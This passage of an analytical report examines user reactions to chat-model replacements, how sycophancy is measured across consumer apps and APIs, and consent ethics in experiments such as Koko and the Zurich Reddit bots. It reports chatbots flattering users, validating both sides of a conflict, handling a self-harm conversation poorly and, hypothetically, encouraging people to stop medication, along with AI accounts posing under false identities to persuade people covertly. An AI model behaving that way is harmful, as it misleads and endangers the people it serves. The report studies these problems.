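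The way the researchers collected posts may have contributed to the apparent decline in tone. Reddit returned at most 1,000 of the highest-scoring posts and 1,000 of the newest, and the researchers added more by following individual users. Because they collected the data between October and December 2025, the earlier months probably contain more popular posts and the later months more ordinary ones. If popular posts are more cheerful, the tone would appear to decline even if the community's mood stayed the same. Data from a similar community devoted to companions on another company's app would have allowed a difference-in-differences comparison.

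Lee and colleagues also surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. Model updates rarely ended these relationships, and some people moved their companion to another company's model. One survey respondent welcomed a companion who was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". The respondents are a small group of volunteers, but their experiences show why the tone of a forum is a poor guide to retention. Someone who moves her companion to Claude may still post every day, even though OpenAI has lost her as a user.

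The fastest study, *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), covers only the first 48 hours. Naito analyzed 150 posts from August 8 and 9, more than 90% of them from X. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 78% expressed emotional attachment to the model, compared with 38% of the 76 English posts. Naito chose the short period because OpenAI might change GPT-5 without notice, and a longer study would then mix reactions to different versions.

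Naito attributes the language difference to culture, since Japanese users may put more weight on relationships. But the search terms may also have found different kinds of people in each language. Memes, jokes and other posts that fit no category made up 32% of the English posts and 14% of the Japanese. Without those, the attachment shares are 56% and 91%, so the difference is smaller but still large. Naito calls the replacement a natural experiment, but the data include no posts from before it and no people who kept GPT-4o, so they describe the protest but can't show how much the replacement changed anyone's attitude.

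Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, posted on X from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both, and 59% fit none of the ten categories Lai used for these and related themes. The attachment figure is lower than Naito's for English posts, perhaps because Naito put each post in a single category and settled doubtful cases in favor of the stronger emotion.

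Lai argues that taking away people's choice turned private grief into collective protest. Among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. This fits many users' stated wish to choose, but only 31 posts used the strongest language, and people demanding their rights are likely to call a change "forced" in the same sentence. Lai treats the result as an association, not as evidence of causation.

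### Why protest isn't retention or benefit

Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by early October, or roughly two million for every account in the sample. The hashtag also selected for people who wanted GPT-4o back, so the posts can't show how common that wish was.

Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when a dissatisfied customer leaves, and voice, when they stay and complain. People who believed their companion existed only inside GPT-4o couldn't take it elsewhere, which may be why they protested so much and seldom wrote about moving to a rival. Their posts may therefore come from some of the users least likely to leave.

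Suppose that 1% of users hate a new model and post about it, but all of them stay because they hope to get the old one back. Another 3% find the new model less useful for spreadsheets and leave without posting. The fall in retention would come entirely from the spreadsheet users, even though all the posts were about lost companionship. If the new model were instead better for spreadsheets and attracted more users, retention could rise despite the same posts.

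Posts can't show who benefits, either. One person may sincerely mourn a model that encouraged him to stop taking his medication, while another may be right that the old model comforted him and the new one doesn't. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the models' replies and at what happened to each person afterward.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, gave GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same scripted messages in 14 emotional conversations and ran each conversation five times. A language model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. Between those two models, the score for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while the score for avoiding harmful or overreaching advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score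 dropped to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

If we treat the conversations as independent, the 95% interval for the change in empathy runs from about −0.13 to +0.33 points, which rules out a large fall on this scale. But the scale may not measure what users missed. Keeman and Keeman didn't score humor, spontaneity or flattery, and people in Lee and colleagues' interviews missed GPT-4o's humor and spontaneity. The scoring system is also a product of the first author's company, and nobody has independently checked its scores against human experts. Finally, the study tested GPT-5-mini through the API with a short supportive instruction, not the full product that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

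Still, the model that people wanted back did much worse on the self-harm conversation, which is a reason not to treat the protest as proof that users lost something good for them. The results also don't prove that the model was bad for them, because the study measured replies to a script rather than anyone's well-being.

### Replika's change in 2023

Replika, a companion app, had a similar episode two years earlier. Italy's data protection authority barred the company from using Italian users' personal data, citing risks to minors and vulnerable people, and the developers restricted sexual features such as erotic roleplay. In a case study that Lai summarizes, users reacted as though their companion had died. A Harvard Business School study, summarized by Keeman and Keeman, also found feelings of loss and betrayal after an abrupt update, and about 37% of the users studied described their Replika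 as a partner. The company later reversed its decision.

*AI-induced sexual harassment (2025)* examines reviews in Google's app store and finds that complaints that the chatbot had made unwanted sexual advances peaked at 2.97% of reviews and fell significantly after the restriction. (The paper dates the peak to both December 2022 and December 2023, but only the earlier date fits its account of events.) The same update thus seems to have upset people who wanted sexual roleplay and helped people who didn't, a difference that a total count of complaints would hide.

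Even the fall in harassment complaints may not mean that harassment fell, because complaints are measured as a share of all reviews. A wave of angry reviews about lost companions would lower that share with no change in harassment. Complaints per active user would be a better measure. The restriction also came amid hostile press coverage and the Italian order, so reviews might have changed even without the restriction.

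It's also hard to know how many users the Replika protest represented. *Me and My Bot (2026)*, a study of Reddit communities about AI companions, found that fewer than 8% of posts about relationships were mainly about sexual roleplay, while companionship and romance were each about six times as common. Sexual roleplay is probably more common than that figure suggests, because people may avoid discussing sex in public and the researchers assigned each post only one main topic. Still, someone who followed only the protest would get a distorted picture of what companion users care about.

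### Verifying which model users received

An outsider who wants to connect any of these reactions to sycophancy needs to know how the model behaved for the people who reacted. Testing the model through the API is cheap and easy to repeat, but the consumer app may add standing instructions, memory, safety filters and routing. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured how much the access mode matters for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

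Klem and Peters used posts in which people described a personal conflict and asked Reddit whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts where Reddit had blamed the poster, a language model judged whether the chatbot's reply validated the poster, softened its criticism, or accepted the poster's version of events. For another 1,000 conflicts, they gave the chatbot each side's account separately. They counted a chatbot as morally sycophantic if it told both parties they weren't at fault.

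| Chatbot | Sycophancy in the consumer app | Sycophancy through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These figures combine the four kinds of sycophancy. If a researcher tested ChatGPT in the app before a replacement and through the API afterward, the switch from app to API could produce an 18-point drop by itself. Applying the same correction for every company wouldn't solve this, because the gap varies in both size and direction. DeepSeek told both parties they were blameless in 82.3% of conflicts through the API, but in only 43.0% in its app.

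The percentages depend on a broad definition. Some validation is appropriate even for a person who was partly in the wrong, and Reddit's verdicts are a rough moral standard. The comparison between app and API is more reliable, since both received the same posts, and the main differences held up when the researchers repeated the app tests. They couldn't determine which feature of the apps caused the differences, and for ChatGPT they couldn't control how much the model reasoned before answering.

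Klem and Peters released a program that automates tests in the consumer apps. Outsiders could use it to send the same prompts every day, which would reveal many unannounced patches and provide a dated record of the model's behavior for a natural experiment. They would have to start before the replacement, because they can't test a model in the app once the company has withdrawn it. Each test begins a fresh conversation and can't reproduce the replies that a long-standing user received, which may have depended on her stored memories and the version the company gave her that day.

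## Consent and research ethics

Suppose a company suspects that its new chat model flatters people into bad decisions. To measure the long-term harm, it has to keep some users on that model for months even though it could give them a safer one. It could ask their permission, but people who know the test is about flattery may stop trusting compliments, and the company would no longer learn how ordinary users react.

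In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), researchers gave some participants a description that didn't match the language model they were using. The paper concludes that people's evaluations depend more on their expectations than on the model's performance, so a user who learns that she has the "flattering" version may well rate it differently than if she hadn't known.

Disclosure doesn't always remove an effect, though. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), researchers told thousands of participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI, and the chatbots still moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. But telling participants they will be talking to an AI reveals much less than telling them what the researchers suspect the AI of doing.

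### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread through posts. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. Depending on the person's user ID, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the feed loaded. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

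Facebook users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own updates, by 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02), and more negative ones, by 0.04 points. These tiny average effects don't rule out harm to some people. Anyone who used Facebook in English could be included in the experiment, and a few people may have reacted much more strongly than the average.

Facebook didn't ask the participants whether they wanted to take part in the experiment. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two co-authors from Cornell University wrote in their 2014 paper that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell's institutional review board, which reviews research on people, decided that the project fell outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

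The journal then published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor in chief, Verma (2014), defended the decision to publish the paper but expressed concern that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

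### Koko's use of GPT-3 in peer support

Koko is a nonprofit service where people ask each other for emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had tried GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on messages to about 4,000 people. The person offering support could have GPT-3 draft a reply, then edit, send or reject it. In his thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, Morris wrote that recipients rated the AI-drafted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times halved. It appears that the supporters decided when to use a draft, and if so, the comparison was not randomized.

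According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Morris also wrote that the support "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped, because "simulated empathy feels weird". If so, the high ratings depended on people not knowing something they cared about.

After protests, Morris said users had known all along. He told Gizmodo Australia that Koko had explained the system when people signed up and had labeled the messages "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". This is hard to reconcile with his thread unless many people overlooked the label, in which case it did little to inform them. He also maintained that the standard user agreement made specific consent unnecessary, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*. Critics replied that people seeking mental health help are owed more than a standard user agreement.

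Koko ended the test. Morris told Gizmodo that the dispute was a misunderstanding and that he shouldn't have tried to discuss the experiment on Twitter. Other companies could easily conclude that it is safer not to publicize such tests.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. One language model inferred each person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their earlier posts, so that another could tailor its arguments. CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025) lists some of the accounts' invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

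The people the bots replied to had not consented. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators say they would have refused permission. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

An ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. But its advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media, and the researchers later switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. The university says the lead researcher had left before the study began, so responsibility lies with the research team. The committee still gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

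Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a Cornell researcher asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people. Losing that trust would affect the whole forum, including members who never got a reply from a bot.

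Later research casts doubt on the claim that the study needed unwitting Reddit users. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion among 3,160 participants on a purpose-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The result is reassuring about hidden political persuasion, but it provides little evidence about sycophancy, which strengthens views people already hold.

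### Terms of service and the case for testing

Informed consent requires that people know what a study involves and what could go wrong, and that they are free to refuse. Terms of service meet none of these conditions, because users give only general permission, often years before anyone has planned the test, and lose the product if they refuse. Fiske and Hauser note in *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data* that people typically don't read such agreements. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that participants do researchers a service and so deserve to know about even low risks.

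Even a fully informed user can't consent for other people. In Cheng and Jurafsky's experiments, sycophantic chatbots made participants less willing to apologize, which can affect people who never agreed to any terms of service, such as a brother who is owed an apology.

The best argument on the other side is that companies change their products for everyone without asking, and few people call that an experiment. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often considered it acceptable to give everyone policy A, or to give everyone policy B, but objected to a randomized test of the two. Michelle Meyer told Nautilus that without tests, such decisions rest on the intuitions of whoever runs the organization.

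Researchers dispute how common this aversion to experiments is. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, point to a statistical problem. Suppose half of respondents rate policy A at 5 and policy B at 1, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 3. If everyone rates the experiment as low as the policy they dislike, it averages 1, although nobody objects to experimenting as such. After correcting for this, Dietvorst and colleagues found no aversion in the seven scenarios they tested.

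*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) argues that some people approve of two policies but still object to an experiment comparing them. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) questions how far this finding extends. But *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) points out that Mažar's team reproduced the effect when it repeated the original study exactly. People do seem to dislike some experiments because they are experiments, but it isn't clear how often.

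The ethical argument for testing is independent of these surveys. Suppose one in 10,000 users suffers serious harm each month with the old model, and two in 10,000 do with the new one. If a company with 100 million users gives everyone the new model, it causes 10,000 additional serious cases a month. Testing it on 154,000 people causes about 15 a month and lets the company compare those people with a control group.

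Current practice also gives companies a reason to test in secret. KevinMD (2014) observed that Facebook would have avoided the controversy if it had run its experiment only for its own purposes and published nothing. Meyer and colleagues, quoted in Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, warn that decision-makers who expect objections may abandon randomized tests or run them secretly.

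### When the company already suspects harm

Meyer and colleagues' argument concerns two policies that are both acceptable. Medical researchers have a similar standard, equipoise, which permits them to randomize patients when experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. An ordinary test of two chat models usually meets this standard, because nobody knows whether a change such as shorter answers or a drier tone will serve users better.

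The standard is much harder to meet once the company has good reason to think that one model does harm. The comparison with an untested release no longer helps justify the test, because the company can keep everyone on the safer model. In the example above, the test then causes 15 serious cases that the company could have avoided. Users' consent through the terms of service would not excuse this, because the company would be withholding a suspicion that a reasonable person would want to know about before agreeing.

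A company may only weakly suspect that a model is harmful, or may suspect that only some of its effects are. Testers may find the model's tone excessive while lonely users find it comforting, and the company may not know which matters more. It can reduce that uncertainty without exposing users to the model by having the model answer old conversations and asking experts to grade the replies. If the experts find that the model encourages people to stop taking their medication, the company should fix it without first measuring how many users would follow the advice.

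If the suspect model is already live, the company shouldn't keep half of its users on it as a control group. If it can't move everyone at once, for instance because it lacks computing capacity for the replacement, it can choose at random who moves first. This is fair and creates a true experiment without prolonging anyone's exposure.

### Which rules apply

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human participants, applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities and journals also apply it to other research. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. An A/B test that a company pays for itself and runs to decide on a release is therefore outside the rule, because it has no federal funding and isn't designed to produce such knowledge. If the company works with a university,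 the university's policies may still apply to university staff.

The rule, whose current version took general effect in January 2019, doesn't always require consent. A review board can waive it if the study poses no more than minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and doesn't adversely affect people's rights and welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform participants afterward. A covert test of slightly warmer greetings might qualify, but a test meant to measure serious harm is unlikely to count as minimal risk.

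The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. It regulates what they do with personal data, so it applies more directly to a test's logs than to users' exposure to a model. A company can use personal data without consent if it has "legitimate interests" that users' interests don't outweigh, but it has to tell users why it uses their data and let them object. Chat logs often contain data about health, sex life, religion or political opinions, and using such data requires explicit consent or another specific exception.

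Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's decisions in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Excessive praise for a poem is far below the threshold of significant harm. A company that knowingly kept a model in use after it talked people out of medical treatment would be at much greater risk of breaking the law. The manipulation ban has no general exception for users who have consented.

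The Act also has consent rules for testing high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, in real-world conditions before they go on the market. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, these rules apply from August 2, 2026. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and a test can last six months, extendable once by another six. A general chat assistant usually isn't classed as high-risk, so a company can test how much the assistant flatters people without asking for this kind of consent.

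### Safeguards and what they cost

A company can do more than the law requires, but most safeguards make the results less informative.

The company can run an opt-in panel, inviting volunteers and assigning them to models at random. This is a true experiment, unlike OpenAI's opt-in alpha phase, which has no control group by itself. The results may not apply to other users, because people who volunteer to test chatbots are probably more alert to the chatbots' faults.

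Volunteers may tolerate explicit warnings. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) told participants that some scenarios might include misleading or emotionally manipulative chatbot behavior and that they could skip any of them, but nobody did. However, the participants were reading and discussing short scenarios, not confiding in a chatbot for months.

Users could give broad consent to a six-month test of versions that differ in style, knowing that the company will reveal the details afterward. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* took this approach. It describes its deception as brief and fully reversed in the debrief, and the study's review board judged that the deception posed no risk of harm. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) adds that an ethics committee must explicitly approve any study that deceives participants.

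Both arms get the same notice, so the comparison stays fair. But if the notice makes everyone more skeptical, the flattering model will do less damage than it would among users who hadn't seen it. A debrief after six months also can't undo much. For example, it won't restore the job of a user who quit because the assistant praised her business plan.

If participants can withdraw their data after the debrief, the results may be biased. Suppose 400 people are harmed in the new model's arm and 300 in the old one's. If half of the 400 are angry enough to withdraw their data, and nobody in the other arm does, the new model will look safer.

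The company should exclude minors and people in crisis from a test of a suspect model, using only information it had before assignment. Age estimates will miss some minors. If someone enters a crisis during the test, the company should move them to the safer model but still count them in their original arm, which makes the difference between the models look smaller.

The bigger problem is that the test omits the people most likely to be harmed. In the earlier example of a model that drove away a sixth of its distressed users and slightly pleased everyone else, a test without the distressed users would miss that loss and show a small gain in retention. A good result therefore doesn't justify releasing the model to the people the company excluded.

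Outside reviewers do little harm to a study's validity and can improve it by making the company choose the outcomes it will measure before the study starts. The Zurich case shows that reviewers must be able to stop a study and that researchers must return to them before changing its design. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias) calls the Zurich experiment unethical but still defends experiments that serve the public. Reviewers whom the company pays and can replace may hesitate to reject a profitable model.

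**Holdouts on the safer model.** If the company releases a new model despite some doubts, keeping a holdout group on the older, safer one protects that group from the new model's risks. The holdout doesn't make the release itself acceptable, though, and comparing the two models becomes less useful as the older one falls behind.

A company that has withdrawn a harmful model can still study what happened to the people who used it, for example by continuing to compare the original arms of a randomized test such as OpenAI's test of HH. This exposes nobody further to the model, but the company can use only the data it recorded at the time, and it may need a new legal basis for using old conversations.

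*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzed the comments that the Zurich bots had already left on Reddit. The forum's moderators had opposed publication of the original study because it might encourage others to experiment on communities without permission. That is a reasonable worry about rewarding the original researchers, but it applies less to an outside team that studies the bots' tactics and gains nothing from how the data were collected.

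### A stopping rule in numbers

A stopping rule sets out in advance how much evidence of harm will end a test. Suppose reviewers who don't know the arms confirm serious cases, such as a reply that encouraged someone to stop taking prescribed medication. They count each affected user once. The arms are equal in size, so if the models are equally safe, each case is as likely to come from one arm as from the other. Outside monitors check the split after 10, 20 and 30 cases:

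| | High bar for stopping | Low bar for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the new model accounts for at least | 9 of 10, 15 of 20 or 21 of 30 cases | 8 of 10, 14 of 20 or 19 of 30 cases |
| Chance of stopping if the models are equally safe | 3.8% | 14% |
| Chance of stopping if the new model doubles the rate | 48% | 76% |

The earlier example assumed rates of one and two serious cases per 10,000 users a month. At those rates, two arms of 154,000 users each would together produce about 46 cases a month, so the monitors would meet roughly once a week.

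The high bar keeps false alarms below the usual 5%, but misses a doubling of serious harm more than half the time. For a model already under suspicion, the low bar is better. It would stop tests of one in seven harmless models, but this only delays a release, whereas continuing to test a harmful model injures people. Even the low bar misses a doubling about a quarter of the time, so a test that runs to the end doesn't prove the model is safe.

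Early stopping also makes the estimate less accurate. If a test ends when 8 of the first 10 cases come from the new model, the model appears to quadruple the risk, but the true increase may be smaller. The company can't observe the effects of longer exposure either, although it can keep following the people it has moved to the safer model.

No stopping rule works well for harm that takes months to appear. If bad business plans begin to fail in the sixth week, everyone who joined on the first day has already had six weeks of encouragement. To limit how many people are exposed, the company can start with 5,000 people per arm and wait until they have passed the point where harm is likely to appear before adding more. The test then takes longer, and the first group is large enough to reveal only large effects.
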